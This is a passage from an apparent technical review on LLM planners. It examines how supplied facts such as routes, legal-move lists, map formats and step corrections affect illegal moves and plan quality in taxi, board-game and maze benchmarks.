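|---|---|---|
| 3 taxis, small map | 1.46 | 1.09 |
| 10 taxis, large map | 1.30 | 2.08 |

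The rate per taxi is about the same at low demand but nearly doubles at medium demand. Because the map grew together with the number of taxis, the comparison can't separate their effects. A larger map means a longer list of roads in the prompt and longer routes to read, and either could cause more mistakes.

Taking the most frequent of several answers barely helped at medium demand, where 20.05 hallucinations remained. The model may make the same mistake each time it reasons about a situation, and the vote then selects that mistake. Su and colleagues report no results for re-prompting or fine-tuning on this map, although the model made the most impossible moves there.

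### Two correct routes and a wrong move

In an appendix, Su and colleagues print a reply that contains two different errors. A taxi at intersection S has a choice of two passengers, at P and Q. The model writes out both routes, shown here with letters in place of the identification numbers:

```
To P:  S, A, B, C, D, E, F, G, P
To Q:  S, A, H, I, J, K, L, Q
```

The route to P lists nine intersections and takes eight moves, while the route to Q lists eight and takes seven. The model outputs that P is closer, plans to collect the passenger there and gives P as its next position.

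Su and colleagues call the wrong comparison a spatial hallucination. It would have done no harm on this turn, because both routes begin with the move from S to A. The routes split only at A, and the model could compare them again there.

They call the wrong next position a reachability hallucination. No link runs from S to P, so the move is illegal no matter which passenger the taxi should collect. The model also answered that the taxi should pick up the passenger now, although it still had eight moves to go.

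The reply format may encourage this confusion. In two of the three worked examples that Su and colleagues print, the taxi is one move from the passenger, so the correct next position is also the end of the route. In the third, the taxi stays where it is. None shows a taxi moving to an intermediate stop, as the taxi at S needed to do, so a model could learn from them that the last number on the route is the answer. Overall, though, adding worked examples reduced the number of hallucinations.

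The written definition of a hallucination doesn't fit this reply. It requires a position that is not a neighbour and is also not on a route to a passenger, and P is on a route:

| Reply from S | Legal | Hallucination under the written definition |
|---|---|---|
| A, the next stop on both routes | Yes | No |
| P, eight moves away | No | No |
| A distant intersection on neither route | No | Yes |

If the software applied this definition literally, the counts leave out every case in which the model named a later stop on a route, so even a count of zero doesn't rule out such cases. The software may have used a stricter test, since Su and colleagues present the reply as an example of a hallucination. An illegal move could be defined more simply as any next position that is neither the taxi's current intersection nor one of its neighbours.

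Neither version of the count detects wrong distance comparisons. A model could send the taxi towards the farther passenger on every turn and still score zero, as long as each move was legal. Su and colleagues write that fine-tuning eliminated spatial hallucinations, but their count supports this only for the choice of next position. The shorter waiting times suggest that the fine-tuned model also compared distances better, but not that it always compared them correctly.

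It is also unclear where the two routes came from. Su and colleagues say the prompt includes shortest routes, but also that the model found these two "by itself", and they don't print the prompt for this reply. If the routes were in the prompt, the model copied them correctly and then misread them. If they weren't, the model did the harder task of tracing two routes through a list of 125 links, then failed to count the stops and pick out the one after S. In both cases, software could have supplied the missing steps in one line: "P is 8 moves away, Q is 7 moves away, and the next stop for either is A."

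### Did the routes help?

The software also has to describe the routes correctly. In two of the worked examples, the "length" of a route is the number of moves, so a route with two intersections has length 1. In the other example, it is the number of intersections, so the same route would have length 2. This doesn't change which taxi is closest, because every length in that example is too high by one. But the model also has to determine whether a passenger is one move away, since a taxi can then collect the passenger immediately. In one example, a taxi with a route of length 2 collects its passenger immediately, but in another, a taxi with a route of that length is two moves away.

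Su and colleagues state in their abstract that including easily computed information in the prompt significantly improves performance. Their February 2025 results don't compare the same model on the same scenarios with and without the routes, which would test this claim. The prompting methods in their tables differ in how the model reasons and whether software checks its answer. In July 2025, they presented the work as a poster at the ICML workshop *Multi-Agent Systems in the Era of Foundation Models*. They repeat the claim in that version's abstract but don't give a figure for the gain.

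The re-prompting result comes closest to testing computed facts in this experiment, because the checker's message is itself a computed fact. However, the message is about a move the model has already proposed, and the model also gets another attempt at the answer. A route in the original prompt comes before any proposed move and adds no extra attempt, so the effect of the routes can't be inferred from the effect of re-prompting.

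Without the routes, the model would have to work them out from the list of links, which is hard for a small model. It would still have the longitude and latitude of every intersection. *LLM-Aided A\* Search in Non-Geometric Network Graphs* (2026) notes that a model can use coordinates on a grid to infer which places are near each other. On a map only 400 metres across, coordinates might often be enough to identify the nearest passenger, although they don't show which streets are one-way. The routes could therefore make a large difference or a modest one.

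*Actively Resolving Contextual Uncertainty for Underspecified Tasks in Natural Language* (2026) compares planning with and without a computed path on another task. Its system, CLUE, uses a language model to plan a path through places that might matter for a vaguely worded request. Software computes a short path through all the points, which CLUE is given as a hint. The test used two to ten random points on a 10 by 10 grid, and results were averaged over 25 trials. With six or more points, the model's paths without the hint were more than 1.5 times as long as the computed ones.

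Without any hint, a language model that only had to find a short path did almost as well as the software. The paper says CLUE's other instructions probably direct the model's attention to what the places mean and away from distance. The computed path therefore helped more to offset a crowded prompt than to offset an inability to find short paths. The taxi prompt is also crowded, with coordinates, links, rules and other taxis' plans, so routes may help there for the same reason, even if the model could work them out alone.

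## Whether a list of legal moves stops illegal moves

Board games make it easy to test whether a computed fact helps a model. A program can list every legal move with very little computation and identify illegal replies with certainty. Researchers can have a model play with and without the list, a comparison missing from the taxi experiment.

How much work the list saves depends on the game. In tic-tac-toe, a move is legal if the square is empty. In chess, a player has to know how each piece moves, check whether another piece blocks the way, and make sure the move doesn't leave their own king under attack. The legality of some chess moves also depends on what happened earlier. Castling, in which the king and a rook move together, is legal only if neither has moved before, and a drawing of the board doesn't show that.

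### Tic-tac-toe

Even in tic-tac-toe, listing the legal moves made a difference for a small model. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained Gemma 2 2B, an open-weight Google model with about two billion parameters, to play against an opponent that moves at random. The prompt shows the board as nine digits, with 0 for an empty square, and the model replies with brief reasoning and the number of a square. They trained it with reinforcement learning, which makes replies that lead to high rewards more likely. A win earns 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, so the average return equals the share of games won minus the share lost.

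Schmied and colleagues trained a model with the list of legal moves in its prompt, which raised its average return from 0.15 to 0.75. When they trained it without the list, it reached only 0.45. The list was part of their standard prompt, so the untrained model presumably had it too when it scored only 0.15.

The model without the list may have scored 0.30 lower because it made more illegal moves in the test games, because it learned less about good play, or both. During training, the program subtracted 5 from the reward whenever it found no valid action in a reply, and it played a random move instead. A model with the list can avoid most of these penalties from the start and learn which squares win games. Schmied and colleagues similarly explain that the list removes the need to discover invalid moves by trial. They measured returns, not illegal moves, so the result doesn't show how much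 each cause contributed. It also doesn't show how well a model trained with the list would play without it.

### Chess with and without the list

In *LLM CHESS*, Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025) had more than 50 models play chess as Black against an opponent that picks legal moves at random. On each turn, the model can request the board, request the list of legal moves, or make a move. It loses the game if it gives three invalid replies to the same prompt or uses ten exchanges without moving. A model's score is its wins plus half its draws, as a percentage of all games, so a model that draws every game scores 50.

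They then varied this set-up for two small reasoning models, xAI's Grok 3 Mini and OpenAI's o4-mini, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Both models ran at low reasoning effort, and each score comes from 30 games.

| Board format | Access to the board | Access to the list | Grok 3 Mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess symbols | On request | On request | 61.7 | 73.3 |
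| Chess symbols | On request | Always in the prompt | 68.3 | 93.3 |
| Chess symbols | Always in the prompt | Always in the prompt | 71.7 | 96.7 |
| FEN | On request | On request | 63.3 | 95.0 |
| FEN | On request | None | 36.7 | 86.7 |

In their main text, Kolasani and colleagues compare the last row with the first. Without the list, Grok scored 25 points lower and o4-mini more than 13 points higher, and they suggest that some models may do better relying on their own reasoning. However, the games without the list also used a different board format, FEN, a one-line notation that records castling rights as well as the position of every piece. Switching to FEN while keeping the list raised o4-mini's score to 95.0.

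The fair comparison is between the last two rows, as Kolasani and colleagues note in an appendix. Without the list, Grok lost 26.6 points and o4-mini lost 8.3. The apparent benefit to o4-mini came from the board format.

The drop for o4-mini is equivalent to turning two and a half wins out of 30 into losses, which could be chance. Grok's drop is equivalent to eight, which is hard to put down to chance. Grok's score of 36.7, being below 50, means it lost more games than it won. In the main test, a random opponent almost never checkmated a reasoning model, which suggests that most of Grok's losses came from invalid replies. Without the list, illegal moves are the most likely kind.

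The effect was probably smaller for o4-mini because it could work out most legal moves from the FEN position. After an illegal move, the program reports the error, repeats the position and allows another attempt, so a model that can usually work out the legal moves has a good chance of recovering.

Always showing the list of legal moves raised Grok's score by 6.6 points and o4-mini's by 20. Both models could already request the list, so this comparison measures the benefit of not having to ask. When the prompt included both the board and the list, the only action left was to make a move, and both models got their highest scores in the table. If a planner needs the same fact on every turn, the program should supply it without being asked.

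### When the list adds little or does harm

*LMAct* (Ruoss, Pardo and colleagues, 2025) tested leading models of 2024, including GPT-4o and o1, on six tasks. The paper first appeared in December 2024, so it provides little evidence about current models, but it contains an unusually large number of comparisons with and without a list of legal moves. Each score is an average over 100 attempts, and each prompt includes one example of expert play.

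The chess experiments varied the board format and whether the prompt asked the model to reason first, which gave 60 direct comparisons, across eight models, of play with and without the list of legal moves. The list raised the score in 51 of them, lowered it in five and made no difference in four. The average gain was only 0.04 on a scale from −1 (losing every game) to 1 (winning every game).

The set-up left little room for a larger gain. The opponent, a weakened version of the leading chess program Stockfish, still won nearly every game, so one more legal move seldom changed the result. The program also replaced each illegal move with a random legal one, so a list could help only to the extent that the model's own legal choice was better than a random move. In the tests by Kolasani and colleagues, repeated illegal moves lost the game, so a list could help more by preventing those losses.

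The largest exception was GPT-4o when it was given the game as PGN, the usual written record of the moves so far. When it wasn't asked to reason first, it scored −0.63 without the list and −0.88 with it. The −0.63 was the best score of any model in these chess comparisons. Language models have probably seen many PGN games in training, so GPT-4o may have played best when it could continue a familiar kind of text.

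The list did the most harm in Phoenix, an Atari shooting game that the models had to play from images. All five models that could take part had their best score without the list. These are their scores when the prompt did not ask for reasoning:

| Model | Without the list | With the list |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 42.8 | 8.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Experimental | 31.8 | 15.2 |
| o1 | 29.0 | 23.0 |
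| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 21.9 | 6.3 |
| GPT-4o | 10.0 | 6.4 |

The models rarely chose illegal actions in this game, so the list had almost nothing to prevent. Ruoss and colleagues don't explain why it lowered the scores, but they found that the models tend to repeat the same action, which works badly in Phoenix because holding down the fire button produces only one shot. No model did better than random play, so all the scores being compared are poor. Even so, the drop shows that a correct and apparently harmless fact can make a planner worse, which is a reason to test the list before adding it.

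Some lists are also too long to print. Ruoss and colleagues never showed the legal actions for crosswords, because the list would have included thousands of words of the right length. The household robot in Xu and colleagues' tests had too many possible actions to list.

### Illegal moves with the list in the prompt

A model given the complete list of legal moves can still choose an illegal one. *SPIN-Bench* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 models every legal move on every turn of tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and chess, and counted how often they broke the rules. A model could try again after an illegal move, but it lost the game after ten in a row. The table shows results for six of the models.

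| Model | Illegal moves per 100 turns: tic-tac-toe | Connect Four | Chess | Chess games lost through illegal moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 38.5 | 20.0 | 63.2 | 96.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 8.1 | 3.9 | 37.1 | 85.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 40.6 | 26.4 | 4.5 | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 22.3 | 11.4 | 1.7 | 5.3% |
| GPT-4o | 1.1 | 0.3 | 2.7 | 5.3% |
| o1-preview | 2.3 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

Yao and colleagues print these numbers as decimals under a percent sign, such as 0.632 for Mistral's chess moves. The table above shows 0.632 as 63.2%, because they define the numbers as ratios and a model that made illegal moves on only 0.6% of its turns would almost never make ten in a row.

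GPT-4o's illegal moves in chess came in clusters. It made fewer than three per 100 turns but still lost about one game in 19 by making ten in a row. If the errors had been independent, this would almost never have happened. In some positions, the model evidently kept choosing illegal moves despite having the list of legal ones and repeated chances to correct itself.

Seven of the 14 models broke the rules more often in tic-tac-toe than in chess, although Yao and colleagues conclude that illegal moves become more common as games become more complex. Their conclusion does hold for Mistral and GPT-3.5 Turbo. A list of legal tic-tac-toe moves has at most nine entries, so its length can't explain these errors. Yao and colleagues suggest that tic-tac-toe is harder than Connect Four in one respect, because a move has two coordinates rather than just a column number. A chess move also has two coordinates,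 but models have seen far more chess notation in training, which may help them copy a move from the list correctly.

Supplying the list does not guarantee legal play, and the rate of illegal moves varied widely among the 14 models. Every model had the list in every game, so the experiment can't show how many illegal moves the list prevented.

The list also does little for a model that struggles with the reply format. Kolasani and colleagues counted mistakes across 76 models and found that 37.9% were illegal moves and 62.1% were replies that the program couldn't read as an action. Thirty-five models lost all 30 of their games through invalid replies or by running out of exchanges, although they could request the list at any time. Claude 3 Haiku lost 90% of its games by using up its ten exchanges, which usually means that a model kept requesting the board and the list without making a move.

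A further test suggests that some of these models could already find suitable moves. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, playing alone, completed 73.6% of its games without a breakdown and scored 41.9. Kolasani and colleagues added other models to propose replies alongside Gemini, and a model that was good at following instructions to combine the proposals into a final reply. The group completed every game and scored 78.9. The extra models supplied no new facts about the position, so many of Gemini's failures can't have come from a lack of information.

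### Working out legality from the rules

In *LUDOBENCH*, Jain and Kumar (2026) withheld the list of legal moves to measure how well models do without one. They used Ludo, a race game in which each player has four pieces, rolls a die and chooses which piece to move. A piece needs a six to enter the board and an exact roll to reach the finish. Jain and Kumar gave six models 480 positions, each with the rules and a die roll, and asked for the number of the piece to move.

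| Model | Illegal replies |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | under 1% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | under 1% |
| Qwen-Plus | 4% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 10% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | about 40% |

These averages hide large differences between types of position. Qwen-Plus made almost no mistakes except when the roll would carry a piece past the finish, where 43% of its replies were illegal. A builder who knows that a model misapplies one rule could add a computed fact for that rule alone, such as "Piece 2 cannot move, because it needs exactly a 3."

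Qwen 2.5 7B made no illegal moves in the three types of position where the roll was a six. Jain and Kumar take this as a sign that simpler decisions are easier for weaker models. Another likely reason is that a six allows almost any piece to move, so even a guess is usually legal. In the eight other types of position, an average of 54% of its replies were illegal. The model seems to have had little ability to tell legal moves from illegal ones.

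Jain and Kumar didn't test the same positions with the list of legal moves, but we can use their figures to work out the most it could help. The list could correct fewer than one in a hundred replies from DeepSeek-Chat and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and up to 40 in a hundred from Qwen 2.5 7B, if that model used it.

None of these experiments tested the leading models of late 2026. Nearly all the moves made by the strongest models tested were already legal, and o1-preview, from 2024, made no illegal chess moves when given the list. Very few of the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro's failures in Ge and colleagues' puzzles came from breaking the rules. The leading models therefore probably make few illegal moves in familiar games.

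Illegal moves are more likely to persist in small, cheap models and in environments with unfamiliar rules. They can also return when a model has trouble reading its surroundings. Ruoss and colleagues found that the Gemini 1.5 models made mostly legal tic-tac-toe moves when they read the board as text, but up to about 60% of their moves were illegal when they saw it as an image. A capable model may also make more illegal moves when it runs at low reasoning effort to save money. Someone building a planner needs to measure the error rate for the model, settings and environment they will use. Code that rejects illegal moves is easy to add and still useful even where that rate is close to zero.

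### Legal moves that lose

A list of legal moves doesn't show which move is best. In Kolasani and colleagues' tests against an opponent that moved at random, GPT-4o completed all 30 games without a rule failure, but it drew 90% of them, lost 6.7% and won 3.3%. Its games averaged 195 moves, counting both sides, and the program stopped them at 200. OpenAI's o3, at medium reasoning effort, could request the same information and won every game in about 40 moves.

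Results from tic-tac-toe also show that a model can make few illegal moves and still play badly. Either player can force a draw with correct play. In Yao and colleagues' tests, Llama 3.3 70B made only 0.2 illegal moves per 100 turns but lost every game against a program that plays perfectly. OpenAI's o1-preview made illegal moves more than ten times as often but played better, drawing 90% of its games.

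In Ludo, two models that almost never broke the rules made opposite choices. When a roll allowed a player either to capture an opponent's piece or to bring a piece home, DeepSeek-Chat always captured. Claude 3.5 Haiku usually brought pieces home but neglected to bring new ones onto the board. A list of legal moves would not have changed either model's preference. Jain and Kumar also compared all six models with a program that looks two moves ahead, and each model chose the same piece as the program only 40% to 46% of the time. The program is an imperfect standard, since it won just 59% of its games against a simple scoring rule, and a different move is not always a worse one.

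A short list of legal moves can still leave a large planning problem. Yao and colleagues also tested OpenAI's o1 on planning problems from ten domains. Its accuracy fell more clearly with the total number of combinations of situation and action than with the number of legal actions at each step. A planner with only three legal moves may need to think many steps ahead to choose between them.

On a map, software can do this part of the work with little computation, because one search gives the remaining distance after each legal move. Chess has no exact measure that is as quick to compute. A chess engine could estimate the value of each legal move, but a program with those estimates could play well without the language model.

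## How to word the facts and how many to give

Software can describe the same map to a planner as a drawing, a list of links or a few sentences about particular places. Models use some of these descriptions much better than others, even when all are correct. Kumar and Cohen (2026) found in *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-Based Planners* that about 2,000 characters of short statements about single steps improved a model's plans more than 20,000 characters of solved routes did.

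### Correcting one step at a time

In this method, the model writes a complete plan in one reply. Its prompt contains the outline of a program, with functions that list the legal moves from a cell, pick the best ones and apply a move. Each function has a name and a description but no code. The model writes out what the program would print, which puts its reasoning into a form that software can read. On the twelve-cell grid, where cells 5 and 8 are walls, part of the reply might look like this:

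```
legal_moves(7) returned 4, 8, 10
best_moves(7) returned 8
apply_move(7, 8) returned 8
```

No program has run. The model wrote all three lines, and the first is wrong because cell 8 is a wall. Kumar and Cohen use such errors on practice problems to improve the prompt:

1. A simulator follows the model's moves from the start and stops at the first illegal one. It ignores everything after that, because an illegal move leads to no defined position.
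2. The simulator computes the correct output for that step.
3. A program adds this output to the function's description as a short example, here `legal_moves(7)` followed by `4, 10`.

The program updates the prompt after every ten problems and shows each example only once. After 60 practice problems, the prompt stays fixed and the model solves 100 new problems without the simulator. In four of the five environments, a practice problem can also produce an efficiency correction, which lists the best moves at the first point where the model made a legal move off the shortest route.

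### Results on a small grid

The simplest environment is an 8 by 8 grid with a wall down the middle and one doorway. DeepSeek V3, an open-weight model from December 2024, had to plan a route from one room to the other, usually 8 to 12 moves long. A valid plan contains only legal moves, and a successful plan also reaches the goal.

| What the prompt contained | Valid plans | Successful plans |
|---|---|---|
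| Map | 16% | 0% |
| Map and 20,000 characters of solved routes | 21% | 9% |
| Map and three worked examples, with a vote among five answers | 59% | 45% |
| Map and program outline | 40% | 33% |
| Map, program outline and corrections | 89% | 89% |
| Program outline and corrections, without the map | 73% | 63% |

The corrections account for the rise from 40% to 89%. The rest of the improvement over the map alone came from the program outline, which included three complete worked examples. In a sample prompt for a 10 by 10 grid, these examples cover 29 moves and state the legal moves at every step. The 2,000-character figure includes only the corrections, so the full prompt was much longer.

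The poor result for solved routes may also be due more to how Kumar and Cohen selected them than to solved routes in general. Their software chose routes whose start and goal were about as far apart as in the new problem, even if the routes ran through a different part of the map. Three fixed examples, combined with a vote among five answers, did much better. The vote alone could hardly have raised success from 0% to 45%, so most of the gain probably came from the examples or some other difference between the prompts.

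The corrections also worked when written as ordinary sentences. Kumar and Cohen added them to a plain prompt for Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model from 2025, on a 10 by 10 maze. The share of valid plans rose from 26% to 63% with a map in the prompt and from 4% to 55% without one. A builder can therefore use this method without the program outline, as long as software can extract the moves from the reply.

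### Valid plans that miss the goal

The other environments were harder. In Sokoban, a worker pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them. Kumar and Cohen used one version with a single box and another with the same kind of layout but no boxes. In BlocksWorld, the model has to restack five blocks. These are DeepSeek V3's results with the program outline, before and after it received the corrections:

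| Environment | Valid plans | Successful plans |
|---|---|---|
| 8 by 8 grid | 40% → 89% | 33% → 89% |
| 10 by 10 maze | 20% → 40% | 16% → 21% |
| Sokoban layout without boxes | 21% → 63% | 17% → 49% |
| Sokoban with one box | 19% → 46% | 13% → 20% |
| BlocksWorld | 50% → 68% | 48% → 66% |

In the maze, the corrections doubled the number of valid plans but added only five successful plans per hundred problems. Nearly half of the valid plans ended somewhere other than the goal, as did more than half of those in Sokoban with a box. Similarly, models given a list of legal moves in board games often still played badly.

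Kumar and Cohen also measured the share of valid plans that entered a trap, a position from which the goal can't be reached. In the Sokoban layout without boxes, this share fell from 50% without corrections to 10% after 210 practice problems. They interpret the fall as partial learning of strategy. But the corrections in this environment also included the best moves from certain positions, which may explain the fall better than the statements about legality. What counts as a trap is also unclear in a layout without boxes, since the agent can step back after any move. Some of the study's other prompts warn about "dead zones", so the traps may have been cells marked as forbidden.

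### Corrections that contain errors

To see how much accuracy matters, Kumar and Cohen corrupted some of the corrections by adding a wrong move, removing a right one or exchanging one move for another. They tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on the maze, with the map in the prompt:

| Source of the corrections | Valid plans |
|---|---|
| Simulator, all correct | 57% |
| Simulator, 10% corrupted | 51% |
| Simulator, 20% corrupted | 47% |
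| Simulator, 50% corrupted | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model that had the map | 35% |

With half of the corrections corrupted, the model still produced nearly two-thirds as many valid plans as it did with all of them intact. The test has no result for the same prompt without corrections, so it can't show whether the half-corrupted set was worth including. The closest comparison is the plain prompt with a map, which scored 26% but also lacked the program outline and its worked examples. The last row of the table shows that even a stronger model produced much less useful corrections, which is a reason to compute them with software wherever possible.

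### Why a complete map can help less than a few statements

A drawn map contains every wall, but a model has to work out the legal moves from it. The model reads the drawing as one long sequence of characters. On the twelve-cell grid, cells 7 and 10 touch, but 8 and 9 come between them in the text, and this gap grows with the width of the map. Before each move, the model has to find its position, pick out the neighbouring cells and check each for a wall. A statement such as "From 7 you can move to 4 or 10" gives the legal moves directly.

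Kumar and Cohen conjecture that models don't consistently retrieve the relevant knowledge from the prompt. They argue that mathematics and programming require general knowledge, which models can learn in training, whereas the walls of a particular maze appear only in the prompt. Their results fit this conjecture, but they didn't examine the model's internal workings to test it.

All the 10 by 10 maze problems used the same walls and differed only in start and goal. Corrections from the practice problems were therefore also true of the test maze, and a model could look them up. Kumar and Cohen believe that the corrections also teach general rules, because corrections from 120 practice problems raised success on 15 by 15 mazes from 9% to 49%. However, the name of the test file for the larger mazes includes "10x10Cutout", which suggests that the larger mazes may contain part of the smaller one.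 A builder shouldn't assume that corrections from one building will help in another.

Which facts the prompt gave mattered most when it had no map. Without a map, 32% of Claude Haiku 4.5's plans were valid when the prompt corrected its first errors, but only 8% were valid when the prompt gave correct statements about randomly chosen positions. With a map, the rates were 59% and 52%, which did not differ significantly. So when there is a map, a few correct statements about almost any positions may help, perhaps because they show the model how to read it.

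Whether to keep the map depends on the model. Kumar and Cohen gave one set of corrections, collected from DeepSeek V3's errors, to three models:

| Model | Valid plans with the map | Valid plans without the map |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 40% | 57% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68% | 29% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 90% | 52% |

The map greatly helped both Claude models but seems to have hindered DeepSeek V3.

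When the model chooses one action at a time and software can read the current state during the task, the software can list the legal moves in every prompt, so collecting corrections is unnecessary. Corrections are more useful when the model has to write a whole plan at once or when the simulator is available only during development.

### Lists, coordinates and drawn maps

Each correction about legality lists the links out of one cell. A builder can also replace the drawing with lists like this for every cell. *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared such lists with character grids on 50 mazes of each size.

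Another option is to give positions as numbers. Martorell (2025), in *From Text to Space*, tested Meta's Llama 3 models on a 5 by 5 grid without obstacles, using six text formats with the same information. Jiang, Luo and Meng (2026), in *Lost in Aggregation*, presented small mazes as coordinates of open cells, as prose, as a drawn map or as an image. The table compares success with the numerical format and with a grid drawn in characters.

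| Study and model | Numerical format | Success with numbers | Success with a drawn grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Martorell, Llama 3.1 8B | Coordinates of agent and goal | 66% | 30% |
| Li and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash | List of links | 86% | 34% |
| Li and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 | List of links | 78% | 26% |
| Li and colleagues, GPT-5-mini | List of links | 30% | 32% |
| Jiang and colleagues, DeepSeek V3 | Coordinates of open cells | 70% | 30% |
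| Jiang and colleagues, GPT-4o | Coordinates of open cells | 15% | 14% |

The numerical formats help in different ways. On an open grid, a model with coordinates only has to compare two numbers to choose between left and right. Coordinates don't show walls, so the open-grid result is weak evidence about mazes. A list of links shows which moves are legal, but the model still has to find the route.

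Models also seem to need explicit reasoning to use a list. The figures from Li and colleagues in the table come from prompts that told the model to think step by step. Without that instruction, Gemini solved 8% of the 5 by 5 mazes from the list and 34% from the drawing. Adding solved mazes to the step-by-step prompt often made no difference or lowered the score. DeepSeek's success rate on 6 by 6 mazes fell from 68% to 44% when the prompt included three solved mazes.

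Maps drawn as grids of characters also did worst on real streets. The system in *GROKE* (2026), which follows walking directions on OpenStreetMap data, did better with structured data or prose. In *Who Takes the Lead?* (2026), a model and a person solve mazes together, and the model receives the maze as a list of links because earlier research favoured that format.

The gap between formats may shrink as models improve. In Martorell's tests, the 90-billion-parameter Llama reached 98% with coordinates, and the two largest models exceeded 74% with every format. Better formats don't make a model follow the rules. *Rule-Compliant Visual Spatial Planning for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) found only limited benefits from training models to write out coordinates or a character map before planning.

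### When extra information hurts

A longer prompt can make a planner worse even if everything in it is true. In *Feedback-Induced Performance Decline in LLM-Based Decision-Making*, Yang, Leitner and Burke (2025) had two small models move an agent through simple grids and gradually added feedback to the prompt. The table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B reached the goal within 100 steps. Each row from the second to the sixth adds something to the prompt used in the row above.

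| Prompt | Open 5 by 5 grid | Open 16 by 16 grid | 9 by 9 grid with a dividing wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and current state | 98% | 98% | 31% |
| + step-by-step reasoning | 98% | 94% | 36% |
| + results of earlier moves | 96% | 64% | 22% |
| + reward for each move | 93% | 63% | 18% |
| + total reward so far | 95% | 79% | 30% |
| + the model's summary of its own strategy | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| Random moves, for comparison | 44% | 11% | 6% |

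The largest drop came from the strategy summary, which the model wrote itself. Unlike a computed fact, the summary could contain mistakes that the model then followed. The record of earlier moves was accurate, but when Yang and colleagues added it, success on the larger open grid fell by 30 percentage points. The best move on an open grid depends only on the positions of the agent and the goal, so the record added little that the model needed.

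Yang and colleagues suggest that the extra text draws attention away from the important parts of the prompt. They didn't test this explanation, and the decline was not steady. Adding the total reward improved Llama's results on all three grids. Adding the results of earlier moves lowered the other model, Qwen 2.5 1.5B, from 92% to 0% on the smallest grid, but it recovered to 63% when the rewards were added too. Both models are small and old, so these effects may be larger or smaller in current models.

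An irrelevant object on the map can also affect a planner. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* placed a key in grids that had no door. GPT-OSS-20B picked up the key in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its inefficient moves went towards the key. It still reached the goal in 98.9% of attempts.

In another test, the grid had two equally short routes, one of which passed a useless key. The agent picked up the key in 67.3% of attempts. It reached the goal in 71.4% of attempts with the key on the map and 75.5% without it, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

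The paper conjectures that the model associates keys with progress because of games in its training data. The prompt may also have contributed, since it still explained how keys and doors work and instructed the agent to pick up a key before opening a door. So a builder who removes the key from the map should also remove the instructions about keys.

Removing too many facts is also a mistake. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) compared the first plans agents made when they had to ask people for information with those they made when given all the hidden information at the start. Complete information substantially improved every model's first plan. When the strongest model, GPT-6.1 Sol, had to ask for the information, its first plan was impossible to carry out in 58% of tasks. The task depended on the facts these agents lacked, but not on the useless key.

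### Choosing what to write

If the planner chooses one action at a time, the prompt should focus on that action. Jiang and colleagues asked models which branch to take at a junction in a 10 by 10 maze. The models were right 48% of the time when this was the only question, but 30% of the time when they chose branches while writing a whole route. They also lost track of their position on long routes. In the smallest mazes, 8% of their moves jumped to a cell that wasn't adjacent, compared with 38% in 20 by 20 mazes.

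In the same paper, Jiang and colleagues tested a program that followed the corridors, backed out of dead ends and consulted GPT-4o only at junctions, with a prompt stating that the agent was at a junction. In mazes seven cells wide, GPT-4o reached the goal in 94% of attempts, compared with 2% when it wrote the whole route at once. Success was 8% when the program didn't back out of dead ends and the prompt didn't mention junctions. Jiang and colleagues emphasise the wording, but the automatic retreat may explain most of the difference, because models writing whole routes almost never got out of a dead end.

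For a single move, the next stop is therefore usually a better fact to give than the full route. It also prevents the error in the taxi experiment, where the model named the end of the route as its next stop. The full route is useful if the planner has to judge the places along it, for example because one street may be flooded. In that case, the prompt should state the next stop separately.

Places need short, distinct names that match the reply format. Coordinates are worth adding if the planner has to judge directions itself, but the prompt must explain how to read them. Coordinates start at the top left in the mazes of Li and colleagues, but at the bottom left in the 8 by 8 grid of Kumar and Cohen. Some prompts put the row first and others put the column first. A model that reads (3, 7) in the wrong order ends up at a different cell, which may also be legal.

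Every number needs a unit. Units would have prevented the confusion between two meanings of "length" in the taxi prompts. Weighted routes can cause a similar confusion. On the grid with the icy cell, the direct route has 4 moves and a penalty of 10. If the prompt gives only "distance 14", it doesn't show that the route is short but dangerous. The wording "4 moves, one of them onto ice" lets the planner take both the length and the danger into account.

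To decide whether a fact belongs in the prompt, a builder can ask whether it could change the best choice. On the twelve-cell grid, a prompt for one move could be as short as this:

```
You are in cell 7. The goal is cell 9.
You can move to:
  cell 4: the goal is then 5 moves away
  cell 10: the goal is then 3 moves away
Reply with 4 or 10.
```

This version leaves out the drawing, the walls and the rest of the route. If someone is kneeling in cell 10, that fact belongs on the same line as the distance that makes moving there attractive.

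## Why agents act against correct information

A planner can have the right fact, clearly worded, in its prompt and still choose badly. In the taxi experiment, the model wrote out two correct routes and then named a place eight moves away as its next stop. A wrong move alone doesn't show whether a model lacked a fact or failed to act on one it had. Adding facts can help when information is missing, but a model that doesn't act on the facts it has may ignore new ones too.

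### Splitting the loss in two

*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a method from decision theory to measure the two faults separately in a language model. The method starts from regret, the value an agent loses by not taking the best action.

An agent at a fork in a corridor considers two states equally likely: either a large parcel worth 10 lies to the left, or a small one worth 6 lies to the right.

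| | Parcel on the left | Parcel on the right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go left | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Go right | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| Learn the state, then choose | 10 | 6 | 8 |

Suppose the agent goes right, which gets it 3 on average. An agent that learned the state before choosing would get 8 on average, so the total regret is 5. Going left would have got 5 on average without any new information. The difference of 2 is the belief-action gap, the value lost by not taking the best action given the agent's own belief. The remaining 3 is the expected value of perfect state information, the further gain from learning the state before choosing.

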